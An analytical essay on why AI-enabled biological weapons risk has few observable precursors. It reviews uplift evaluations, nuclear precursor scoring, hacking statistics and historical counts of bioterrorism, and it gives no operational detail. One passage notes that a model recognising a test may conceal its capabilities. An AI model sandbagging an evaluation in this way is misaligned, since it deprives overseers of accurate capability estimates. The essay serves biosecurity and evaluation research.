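# Why AI-enabled biological weapons risk has few observable precursors, and what can stand in for them

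## What biological uplift evaluations claim, and what could check them

A biological weapon is a living organism, or a toxin produced by one, used to cause disease, death or contamination. States have run secret programmes to build such weapons, and a few groups and individuals have tried on a smaller scale. In the 2020s, people also began to worry that a general-purpose AI model might enable someone to build a weapon they couldn't have built before, by supplying the knowledge or sustained technical help they lacked. The companies that build the leading models now test for this, usually before release, and publish some of the results.

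A biological attack has several stages. Someone must want to cause mass harm, decide to use a biological weapon, and plan the attack, choosing an agent (the organism or toxin) and a target. They must then acquire materials and equipment, produce the agent in a laboratory, prepare it for release, and release it without getting caught or falling ill. To cause harm, the agent must then reach people and sicken them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study for Amazon, uses much the same stages and considers only attacks that aim at 100 casualties or more (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A plot can fail at any stage, and one that fails early may leave nothing for an outsider to notice.

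The risk depends as much on who attempts an attack as on how they attempt it. A lone person lacks expertise and practical skill, so an AI model mainly adds information and troubleshooting, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). An organised group can pool skills and premises and turn the same information into a working capability. Insiders, such as laboratory staff, can bypass checks that would stop an outsider. States already have experts, so they gain less in relative terms, though a modest gain for a well-equipped programme could matter more in absolute terms. A test result for one of these populations therefore does not apply to the others. AI companies first concentrated on help to novices, but by 2026 their doubts had shifted to help for trained scientists.

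Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for focusing on biology even though the models are general-purpose. Unlike most weapons, a virus can spread far beyond the place where it is released. Cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and easily available equipment have also lowered the material barriers, so lack of know-how makes up a larger share of the barriers that remain.

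### Uplift and the ways of measuring it

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other tools, such as an internet search. Dangerous-looking output alone does not establish uplift, because the same person might have found the same information in a library. Yet developers use the term "uplift evaluation" for tests that differ widely in cost and realism, including many with no human participants.

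Question sets are the cheapest kind of evaluation. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety. Its questions cover troubleshooting in virology experiments and draw on tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. The question writers tried to make the answers impossible to find online. In the usual format, each question offers four to ten statements, and test-takers score only if they select every correct statement and no false ones. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields.

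Models now score far above that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released to vetted users in September, reports a VCT score of 58%. Models that anyone can download are close behind. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the best of 13 open models scored 56.4% on the 107 of 279 questions that need no images, compared with 21.1% for experts. But VCT measures what the model knows, and Reflection AI points out that it does not measure whether anyone would succeed in a laboratory or whether a user would do better with the model's help.

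Some newer automated tests give the model a long task and a set of tools instead of a question. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe the aim as a shift from testing whether a model knows biology towards testing whether it expands harmful capabilities. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two exercises in designing a pathogen acquisition process from start to finish, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. But a more realistic task does not guarantee a meaningful score. Anthropic intends to retire one test of DNA design because it increasingly doubts that a high score is good evidence that the design would work biologically.

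In planning exercises, Anthropic gave contractors up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet, and another group could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had eight to ten people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with the newest Claude models wrote markedly better plans.

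Amazon's exercise was much larger, with 527 non-experts, about 140 of them working on biology. Each biology participant played a lone attacker with $7,500 and received an agent and a target. Some planned without the model and revised their plan with it the next day, some planned only without it, and some had it from the outset. This design let Gupta and colleagues measure help in writing a plan separately from help in improving one. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which involved the model. A gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant, came to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. The biology results did not meet that standard. The team also asked whether the plans looked reliable enough to work, using as a benchmark the share of known past attempts that had turned into attacks. Gupta and colleagues report that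 the plans were "never physically executed", so the graders' probabilities are projections.

Wet-lab trials come closest to measuring real-world uplift. Participants carry out real laboratory procedures with biological materials, and only some of them have help from an AI model. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants and found no uplift, and larger trials have followed. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, describes uplift studies as expensive, slow and ethically constrained, and concludes that they cannot replace tests on the model alone.

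### What companies decide on the strength of them

Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to a novel weapon. The company treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, and responds with filters that block dangerous exchanges in real time, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against model theft. It also sells the same model to the general public as Claude Fable 5.1, with extra restrictions on biology, and to vetted institutions as Mythos 5.1. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI,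 Google DeepMind and xAI have all said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and have added safeguards.

Developers can also change a model in response to test results before anyone outside the company sees it. Amazon's exercise did find material uplift for radiological weapons. The company trained the model against it, updated its content filter, and repeated the test until the model fell below the threshold.

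Similar scores can lead to different decisions. Reflection AI's model, Beam, got 52% on the text-only VCT questions, more than double the experts' score. The company judged that Beam would have a "Limited" effect on the risk of biological weapons and made it available for download. Anthropic restricts access to its model, which got 58% on a version of the test that includes images. The two versions differ, both companies weighed other evidence, and several open models with comparable scores were already available when Beam was released, so the contrast does not show that either company made a mistake. It does show that these decisions depend heavily on judgement, and the scores cannot be used to determine which company, if either, judged badly.

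### Four tiers of evidence

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks the types of evidence about this risk. Theoretical arguments, which draw on past weapons programmes, expert interviews and forecasting exercises, rank lowest. They brought researchers and money into the field, but they do not persuade sceptics. Model evaluations are one level higher. A question set costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and far less to run again on each new model. The essay compares these evaluations to test-tube studies in drug development, which are more informative than theory but much weaker evidence than a clinical trial.

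The third tier consists of real-world uplift studies, which cost millions to run with enough participants. SecureBio's essay accepts only one so far, by the research group Active Site, as large enough. Even a good study goes out of date quickly, because a new generation of models may arrive two months after it ends. The essay therefore proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", which are patterns in cheap tests that track what happened to people in an expensive trial. For instance, if a model led participants into a particular laboratory mistake, asking its successor about that mistake might show whether it would do the same. Such correlates would link the second tier to the third, but would not link either tier to attacks.

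The fourth tier is actual AI-enabled incidents and near misses, and the essay's heading for it adds "we hopefully never get here". The closest public examples don't qualify. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which reported that hundreds of users had asked chatbots about dangerous pathogens and in several cases received detailed instructions. Asking such questions is evidence of curiosity or perhaps intent, but not that anyone came close to building a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents five cases of worrying biological research on the company's platform, but doesn't assert that the scientists meant harm.

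A real incident would not settle the matter either. Investigators would need counterfactual attribution, meaning proof that the act would not have happened, or would have failed, without the AI system. A SecureBio author guesses that the first offenders will be people who could almost have managed alone and "merely got a little extra help". Even complete chat logs might not show whether such a person would have acted, or succeeded, without the system.

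### Why a high score is hard to read

Most of the evidence therefore comes from the second tier, which was already becoming less informative by June 2025, when Ho and Berg reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. Question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the public sets had saturated. Models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Of the three most commonly used sets, only VCT had not saturated, and Ho and Berg also thought it the most informative.

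The reviewers had specific complaints about the other two. They thought the multiple-choice questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy often resembled a science quiz. ProtocolQA, part of a broader biology benchmark, has 82 questions that ask the model to find an error introduced by changing or removing a step in a published laboratory procedure (*Code World Model Preparedness Report*, 2026). The reviewers objected that a real attacker could look up the correct procedure, and that it is hard to say what danger the skill of spotting planted errors corresponds to.

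Evaluations that companies keep private are no easier to interpret. For its planning trial with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set one threshold of concern at five times the control group's score of 25%. Ho and Berg noted that this seems to require a score of 125%, and that the published account gave neither the grading rubric nor the range of possible scores. Some secrecy is prudent when the rubric might help an attacker, but it also means that readers have to trust a result reported by a company with a commercial interest in it.

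If a model does badly on a test of relevant knowledge, despite testers' serious efforts to draw out its best performance, that is a fair reason to think it adds little danger. A good result shows almost nothing about the danger, because the model might be able to coach a novice through real laboratory work or might only be good at tests. People who doubt the threat point to obstacles that text-based tests hardly measure, chiefly manual skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg thought these objections reasonable but not decisive. They concluded that the evaluations gave no strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic had been largely right to tighten its safeguards because the possibility was plausible and nobody could rule it out.

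SecureBio's author also warns that test scores can be too high or too low. Answers may leak into training data and inflate a score. A determined user may get more out of a model than a standard test does, and a model that recognises a test may conceal what it can do. Usefulness can also increase suddenly. Coding agents spread abruptly once they became good enough for real work, and nobody knows where the equivalent point is in biology or which score would mark it.

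The best VCT scores remain below 60%, so the test has not saturated, but this offers little reassurance. Low scores were the only results with a fairly clear meaning, and strong models no longer get them. On SecureBio's companion test about human pathogens, all 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the expert reference.

### What Anthropic can no longer rule out

Anthropic's own statements show this loss of certainty. In May 2025 it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices with known weapons, and it added safeguards as a precaution. On the separate question of help to sophisticated users, Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that evaluations had clearly placed its 2025 models, including Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, "well below the threshold" for meaningfully assisting such a user in dangerous biological research. It wrote that the evidence for its current models is no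 longer certain and that it cannot give the same assurance about them.

This is compatible with the company's finding that no model has yet crossed CB-2, because helping an expert is a lower bar than replacing one. But the margin is shrinking. In June 2026 Anthropic called the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. In September, the biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, the level at which a model saves an expert meaningful time. They found it weak at new ideas and prone to confident errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. It objects that the finding relies on the subjective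 ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check.

More experts and an independent check would improve the estimate of what the model can do. But evaluations would still only give evidence of a capability and, as Anthropic itself states, cannot demonstrate that anyone would ever use it to develop a weapon. That also depends on a person's intentions and every later stage of an attack.

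In most fields that make predictions, people can eventually check their methods against events. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred days knows how far to trust the model. Uplift evaluations are harder to check. If an evaluation gives a high result and ten years pass without an attack, it may have been wrong. It may also have been right, but nobody tried, the safeguards held, or a plot failed in a laboratory that no one ever searched. If the result is low and someone who consulted the model carries out an attack, that person might have succeeded anyway. Companies also act on what they find, as they should. They test a model without safeguards and release it with them, so a correct warning helps prevent the event that would have confirmed it. It is therefore unclear what observable event, short of a catastrophe, would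 show whether an evaluation was right or wrong.

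## What counts as a precursor event

Some industries face catastrophes that happen too rarely for engineers to learn much by counting them, so the engineers study smaller events instead. A precursor event is an observable event on the path to a catastrophe that engineers can use to estimate the catastrophe's probability. For example, suppose a nuclear reactor loses its outside power supply and the backup generators start as they should. The core doesn't melt, but one of the failures that can lead to a meltdown has happened. Engineers know roughly how likely the remaining failures were, so they can estimate how likely a meltdown was.

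The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used this idea since 1979. It ranks incidents by how likely they would have been to lead to severe damage to a reactor's core "if additional failures had occurred". So an event counts as a precursor only if it fell short of the catastrophe and someone can measure by how much.

### Near misses, indicators, surrogates and hoaxes

A near miss is an event that came close to catastrophe, and most precursors are not near misses. In 1975 an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that knocked out all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. The NRC puts the probability that the fire would lead to core damage at 0.4. In 2024 the operators of a Texas plant found that a relief valve had been out of order, and the preliminary estimate of the same probability was 3 in a million. Both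 incidents are precursors under the NRC's rules, but only the fire was a near miss in the ordinary sense. Some near misses are also not precursors. Plotters who quarrel and give up may have been close to success, but their plot doesn't count as a precursor because nobody can work out how close they were.

A leading indicator is a quantity that tends to change before the outcome does, whether or not it is a step toward that outcome. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes one from computer security. In early November 2026, British officials cited the growing number of software flaws that companies were finding and fixing as a sign that AI was transforming hacking. The developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. Experts had not yet seen a matching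 rise in attacks, but the surge in patches may be a warning of one, even though patching is not a stage of an attack. Cheaper DNA synthesis and rising scores on virology tests might be leading indicators for biology, but there have been too few biological attacks to find out.

A surrogate measure takes the place of an outcome that is too slow, rare or dangerous to measure directly. Doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke because long trials have shown that lowering it reduces the risk of stroke. Uplift evaluations also rely on surrogates. They use a test score, or a novice's success with a harmless organism, in place of an attacker's success with a dangerous one. No one has done equivalent trials to show how well these surrogates predict an attacker's success.

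A hoax imitates an attack but contains no means of causing the harm. It can be frightening and expensive, and it may be a serious crime, without being a step towards a catastrophe.

### How the nuclear regulator scores an incident

A review panel recommended in 1978 that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission make more use of operating experience to assess risk. The agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main aim was to estimate the combined risk from all US plants over a given period, rather than the risk from any single plant.

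The Three Mile Island accident shows why such a programme might help. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, an incident that NRC analysts later scored at 1 in 1,000. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and part of the core melted.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure. Federal rules require plant operators to report certain kinds of incident. Contractors at the Idaho National Laboratory check each report against a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system, and discard about 85% of the reports. An NRC analyst examines the rest. A simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions is often enough to show that an incident was minor. Otherwise, the analyst does a detailed study.

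The detailed study starts from a computer model of the risks at that plant. The model contains the events that could start an accident, the equipment and human actions that could stop it, and a probability of failure for each. The analyst alters the model to match the incident by giving anything that failed a failure probability of 1 and leaving the other probabilities unchanged. The model then gives the probability that the core would have been damaged. The analyst first calculates this as if the staff could not repair or restore anything, then considers what they could have fixed in time. A second analyst and a manager check the work, and if the incident counts as a precursor, the plant's operator has 30 days to comment.

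For example, suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power while one of its two backup generators is under repair. Both things have happened, so each gets a probability of 1. If the other generator fails to run on 1 occasion in 50, and the staff then fail to restore power in time on 1 occasion in 20, the probability of core damage given the incident is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000. Real models have far more branches but combine the probabilities in the same way.

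The NRC calls this figure the conditional core damage probability. Some incidents have no starting event. For example, inspectors may find that a backup generator was broken for three months in which nobody needed it. For these, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An incident normally counts as a precursor if this probability or increase is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

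The cut-off is partly a convention. If an incident involves a starting event, its figure must also exceed that of a certain standard breakdown at the same plant. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024 did not count as a precursor because its figure was 6 in a million, below the 18 in a million for the standard breakdown there.

Once incidents have probabilities, the NRC can add them up. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives figures for four recent ones. A loss of outside power at the South Texas plant scored 4 in a million, and the faulty relief valve there scored 3 in a million. At the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the failure of a backup generator scored 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other. The sum is:

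(4 + 3 + 10 + 5) × 10⁻⁶ = 22 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 45,000

This sum is the average number of core-damage accidents to expect from four such incidents. The two Sequoyah figures come from a single failure, but they can still be added because averages add whether or not the events are independent. The sum is also an upper limit on the probability that at least one of the four would have ended in core damage. The Browns Ferry fire alone scored about 18,000 times the sum.

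A few serious incidents usually dominate such totals. The NRC found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them made up about 65% of the total risk. This limits how precise the total can be. If incidents occur independently, a count of 74 has a typical random error of about √74, or 12%. But when two incidents account for 65% of the risk, the random error in the total is at least 0.65/√2, or 46%, before allowing for mistakes in the models. The total is still useful as a rough estimate, because no US reactor suffered core damage in that decade, and a regulator who counted only accidents would have recorded zero every year.

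### Four conditions for a good precursor

The nuclear method can be written as a short formula. Let N be the number of precursors that people have counted in T years. Let d be the detection probability, meaning the chance that someone notices and recognises such an event when it happens. Let p be the probability that one of these events leads to a catastrophe. Then:

expected catastrophes per year = N ÷ (d × T) × p

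Dividing by d corrects for events that nobody noticed. The contributions of different kinds of precursor can be added, as long as no route to the catastrophe is counted twice. Each part of the formula sets a condition that events must meet to be counted.

The event has to be on the causal path, or p has no clear meaning. The estimate covers only paths that pass through the event. To cover more of them, the NRC screens for many kinds of failure, and its reviewers can add any other incident they think could have damaged a core. A count of suspicious DNA orders, by contrast, would miss an attacker who obtained an organism in some other way.

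A precursor event has to happen often enough for its count to be reliable. With four events, the random error is about half the count, and with one event it is as large as the count.

Someone has to see a precursor event when it happens. The detection probability needn't be 100%, but it has to be approximately known and fairly steady. Otherwise a rise in the count may only mean that people are looking harder. US nuclear plants have a legal duty to report events, and inspectors also visit them. An inspection revealed one of the ten precursors in 2024, for which the plant had filed no event report. Having inspections as a second source gives the regulator some idea of what the plants' reports miss.

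Finally, someone has to be able to estimate the chance that the event leads to a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers can do this because they have records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail, including in routine tests. Deliberate attacks are harder to model because an attacker who meets an obstacle may find a way around it. The NRC's precursor programme, the best-developed example, leaves out security-related reports, so it offers no ready-made method for deliberate acts. The estimate also has to remain valid for long enough to be useful. The rate of nuclear precursors showed no significant trend over the decade to 2024, but AI developers release new models several times a year, so the success rate of last year's attackers may be a poor guide to this year's.

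Small gaps in this knowledge combine to make estimates of the risk very uncertain. Suppose police uncover five serious biological plots in ten years. If they detect half of all plots, there is about one a year, and if they detect 5%, there are about ten a year. If experts put the chance of a plot causing a catastrophe between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected rate of catastrophes is anywhere from one in 10,000 years to one in ten years. That range is too wide to show that any uplift evaluation is wrong.

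### Four hard cases

The table applies the four conditions to four kinds of event that look like possible precursors to biological attacks.

| Event | Is it on the path to an attack? | Is it frequent enough to count? | Does anyone see it? | Can anyone estimate the chance of catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-powder hoax | No | Yes | Nearly always | Yes, it is zero |
| Seized toxin ingredient | Yes, usually to a poisoning | Hardly | Only if police find it | No |
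| Flagged DNA order | Occasionally | Probably | Only if the provider checks orders | Not without following up each order |
| Dual-use grant application | Rarely, and through other people | Yes | Yes, the funder | No |

In a white-powder hoax, someone mails a harmless powder with a threatening letter. The sender wants attention, so the event is easy to detect. But no further failure could make the powder cause disease, so the expected number of outbreaks from hoaxes is zero, however many there are. Hoaxes might have some value as a leading indicator if senders sometimes go on to attempt a real attack.

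If the sender wrongly believed the powder was a deadly agent, the same envelope with the same result would be a failed attack, and a more skilled sender might have killed people. Investigators therefore can't classify the event from the powder alone. They need to know what the sender intended and, if it was an attack, why it failed, and they may never find out.

Seizing a toxin ingredient is closer to a true precursor. Someone caught with the raw material for a poison and a plan to use it has already taken several steps towards an attack. However, a toxin doesn't multiply or pass from one person to another, so most such plots threaten only a few people. The arrest may therefore be a reasonable precursor to a murder, but we can learn very little from it about the risk of a pandemic. Because the police interrupted the plot, analysts would also have to judge how it would have gone otherwise.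 Nuclear analysts face a similar problem when they consider what plant staff might have repaired, but they have a model of the plant and far more experience of comparable incidents.

A DNA provider flags an order when the sequence or the customer fails its check. Lawful researchers can trigger flags too, so the number of flagged orders means little unless someone finds out what each customer wanted the DNA for.

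The grant application is the best documented of the four. A scientist asks a funder to support dual-use research, meaning work that could serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The funder has the date, the applicant's name and the full plan. But the application has no direct link to an attack, which would normally require someone else to steal the material or misuse the results. A laboratory accident would be a more direct route to harm, but it is a different kind of event from an attack. The number of dual-use applications will also rise if the funder broadens its definition of dual use, even though the danger stays the same. And if scientists start using AI to write their proposals, the number of "AI-assisted" dual-use projects will rise even if no one is interested in weapons.

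All four events are therefore at most partial signals, meaning observations that bear on the risk but fail one or more of the conditions. A partial signal can still change a reasonable person's estimate, but it can't be put directly into the formula.

### Why hacking is easier to track

AI companies also test whether their models could help hackers, and there is much more real-world evidence to compare with those tests. A hacked company usually has a reason to investigate, its computers may have logged what the intruder did, and the law often requires it to tell a regulator.

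On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, explains that the attackers were using software originally designed for authorised security tests, in which an AI model carries out much of the attack. These tools try many weaknesses in quick succession, which makes them noisy and leaves defenders plenty of data. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct the model's part in an attack. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an intrusion at a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave only basic instructions, and the AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Investigators of a biological plot would rarely have such a complete record of what the attacker and the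 AI each did.

Japan has actual counts of data breaches because its privacy regulator requires companies to report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), a staff article on the website Nippon.com, the regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June 2026, and then 830 in the first 16 days of October. The total from April to mid-October was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a figure of 303 for September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold in October. Six of the 2,094 incidents each exposed the data of more than 10 million people. We can therefore estimate that about 1 in 350 reported breaches becomes that large, but we have no similar figure for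 biological plots.

AI's role is still uncertain from these data. The NCSC didn't say how many attacks there were, so it's unclear how large the "marked" rise is. The Japanese figures cover all kinds of unauthorised access. The Nippon.com article says many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but doesn't say what share or how they were identified. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some security firms blame AI for giving them more work than they can handle, and that others disagree.

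The counts can also mislead. The Japanese regulator's figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, and one attack can produce many reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that a November attack on a single Japanese service provider led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. It also cites a private survey that found 237 breaches in all of November, far fewer than were reported to the regulator in half of October. The two sources evidently count different things, so someone who switched from one to the other could mistake a change of method for a fall in hacking.

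Even a perfect count of AI-assisted attacks would not show which ones would have happened without AI. The NCSC stressed that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its view that the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". On this account, AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but some of the victims might have been hacked later anyway. To measure AI's effect, investigators would need to know what share of breaches involved AI before and after the tools spread, and how similar attackers fared without them.

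The NCSC warned that future tools may be designed more for stealth. That would make each attack harder to detect, so the number of known attacks could fall while the real number rose.

Still, predictions about AI and hacking can be proved wrong quickly. Anyone who forecast in September that reported breaches in Japan would stay flat was proved wrong within weeks, whatever caused the rise. Someone who makes the equivalent forecast about biological attacks may wait decades to find out whether it was right.

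### The scarcity argument

The reasons for this difference can be stated as an argument with three premises:

1. Biological attacks are rare, so there are too few to count.
2. People who attempt them hide what they are doing, so outsiders learn of few attempts.
3. Most attempts fail in the laboratory, and nobody outside sees the failure.

Almost no observable events meet all four conditions for a precursor. There are therefore too few precursors to estimate the probability of an AI-enabled biological attack by counting them, or to validate an uplift evaluation against the count. This scarcity doesn't mean the risk is either low or high.

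Biology is unusual because so much can go wrong before there is a victim. A failed experiment in a private laboratory may leave only some waste, whereas a failed computer intrusion may leave a trace on the target's machines. Secrecy alone would not hide the precursors, since hackers also hide and their victims often find out. Rarity alone would not hide them either. Core damage in reactors is rare, but the NRC can manage the risk because it sees the smaller failures that come first.

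The third premise is the hardest to defend, because it's difficult to know that there are many failures if nobody sees them. The evidence has to come from the few efforts that investigators uncovered afterwards and from trials in which researchers watch people work. It's also possible that hardly anyone tries, in which case there are few hidden failures, and precursors are scarce because attempts are scarce.

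The number of secret attempts affects how much AI could increase the risk. Suppose one world has 100 secret attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and another has one attempt a year with a 1 in 100 chance. Both can expect one successful attack per century, so they look identical to someone who sees only successful attacks. If AI raised the chance of success per attempt to 1 in 50 in both, the first world could expect two successful attacks a year and the second could expect one every 50 years.

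## Rare attacks, and what years without one can show

The scarcity argument's first premise is that biological attacks are rare. This is the easiest of the three to check, because several researchers have compiled lists of attacks from public sources. Their totals range from about twenty to nearly two hundred, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

### How many attacks there have been

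In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) searched for every reported case since 1900 in which someone used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. By the 2001 revision, Carus had looked into 269 allegations and confirmed 180 cases that didn't involve a government. Most of these (137) were threats or hoaxes, and only 21 involved the use or attempted use of an agent. Those 21 cases had 881 known victims, 751 of whom fell ill in a single attack by the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon in 1984. Ten people died, all in ordinary crimes rather than terrorist attacks. The list ends in December 2000, so it leaves out the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

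The newest count comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes START's database of 593 events from 1990 to 2024. In these events, people or groups outside government, usually with an ideological motive, used or pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 22% of the events, or roughly 132, involved a biological agent. Many of these were plots that the plotters abandoned or the police stopped. Only 28 got as far as an attack or attempted attack, which is fewer than one a year.

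*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier version of the same database and counted 123 biological events from 1990 to 2020, with 19 deaths and 59 injuries. The Global Terrorism Database, a general list of terrorist attacks, has only 33 biological attacks from 1970 to 2019, with 806 injuries. Its injury count is higher because it goes back far enough to include the Rajneeshees' attack.

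| Source | Period | What it counts | Number | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carus | 1900–2000 | Confirmed cases, including threats and hoaxes | 180 | 10 |
| Carus | 1900–2000 | Use or attempted use | 21 | 10 |
| Global Terrorism Database | 1970–2019 | Terrorist attacks | 33 | 9 |
| Tin and colleagues | 1990–2020 | Mostly ideological events, including plots | 123 | 19 |
| Binder | 1990–2024 | Mostly ideological events, including plots | About 132 | Not given |
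| Binder | 1990–2024 | Attacks and attempted attacks only | 28 | Not given |

Even the number of deaths is uncertain. Tin and colleagues counted 980 deaths from all four kinds of weapon, whereas Binder counted 546 despite having four more years of data. Binder included only people killed by the agent itself, so the earlier total probably includes some who died in other ways during the same attacks.

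The total also depends on which motives are counted. START keeps a separate, much newer database of crimes without an ideological motive, which contains nine more biological attacks, mostly from the past decade. Four of the five toxin attacks aimed at a US president since 2012 are missing from the main database because START considers them purely criminal. Anyone studying whether AI makes poisoning easier would want to include all five.

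Counts of attacks also depend on reporting. The Chinese authorities reported 22 events for 1998, all by one group, and only two in the other 34 years. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, published estimates of the frequency of biological crimes and terrorism run from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year. Even the highest estimate is small and includes many incidents that harmed nobody, so the premise that attacks are rare still holds.

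Trends in such small numbers are easy to misread. Of Carus's 180 cases, 153 date from the 1990s, and *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker 1999) also described incidents and hoaxes with toxic or infectious agents as increasing. START's data show a general decline since about 2000, with a few surges, so a reader today would draw the opposite conclusion about the trend from a reader in 1999.

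### Few attackers used anything contagious

Counts of biological attacks combine weapons that work very differently. Toxins don't spread from person to person, and neither does anthrax, although a living bacterium causes it. An epidemic requires a contagious agent, and contagious agents account for the fewest recorded attacks.

In Tin and colleagues' count, ricin, a plant toxin, accounts for 51 of the 123 biological events, anthrax for 18 and botulinum toxin for 13. The agent is unknown in another 32. HIV, the only contagious agent they list by name, accounts for three. START also records the agent attackers intended to use, so a failed attempt to make ricin still counts under ricin. Binder reports that every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has involved a toxin.

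Carus's older list includes many more cases involving living organisms, but most of them were anthrax hoaxes. At least 113 cases involved anthrax, and someone actually had it in only three of them. Several murderers did use contagious organisms, such as typhoid bacteria, to infect chosen victims or contaminate food, but none killed more than three people. Carus found no evidence that any perpetrator had grown a virus.

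A few people have wanted to kill on a huge scale. Carus describes a group, R.I.S.E., that hoped to wipe out most of humanity so that the species could start again, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo also sought mass murder. Carus judged that such people lacked the capability to carry out their plans. If that is what stopped them, the historical record may be a poor guide to the risk when an AI model can supply some of the missing skill.

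The 28 attacks in START's database are enough to estimate roughly how often biological attacks of any kind happen, with a random error of about 19% (√28/28). They are nearly useless for estimating the risk of an epidemic, because most of them should be assigned a probability of catastrophe at or near zero in the precursor formula, and nobody knows what probability to assign the rest.

### What zero events can rule out

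*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a contagious disease that causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years. No attack in any of these lists came close to that death toll, so we have to estimate the yearly probability of an attack that causes an epidemic from zero events.

Doctors often face this problem. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death that complications may still happen. They recommended a simple formula for the highest risk that fits such a record. If nothing has gone wrong in n operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. After 300 operations without a death, the surgeon can exclude a risk above 1% but not one of 0.5%.

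If events happen independently at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). This chance is 5% when rn is about 3, which means r is about 3/n, and it is lower at any higher rate.

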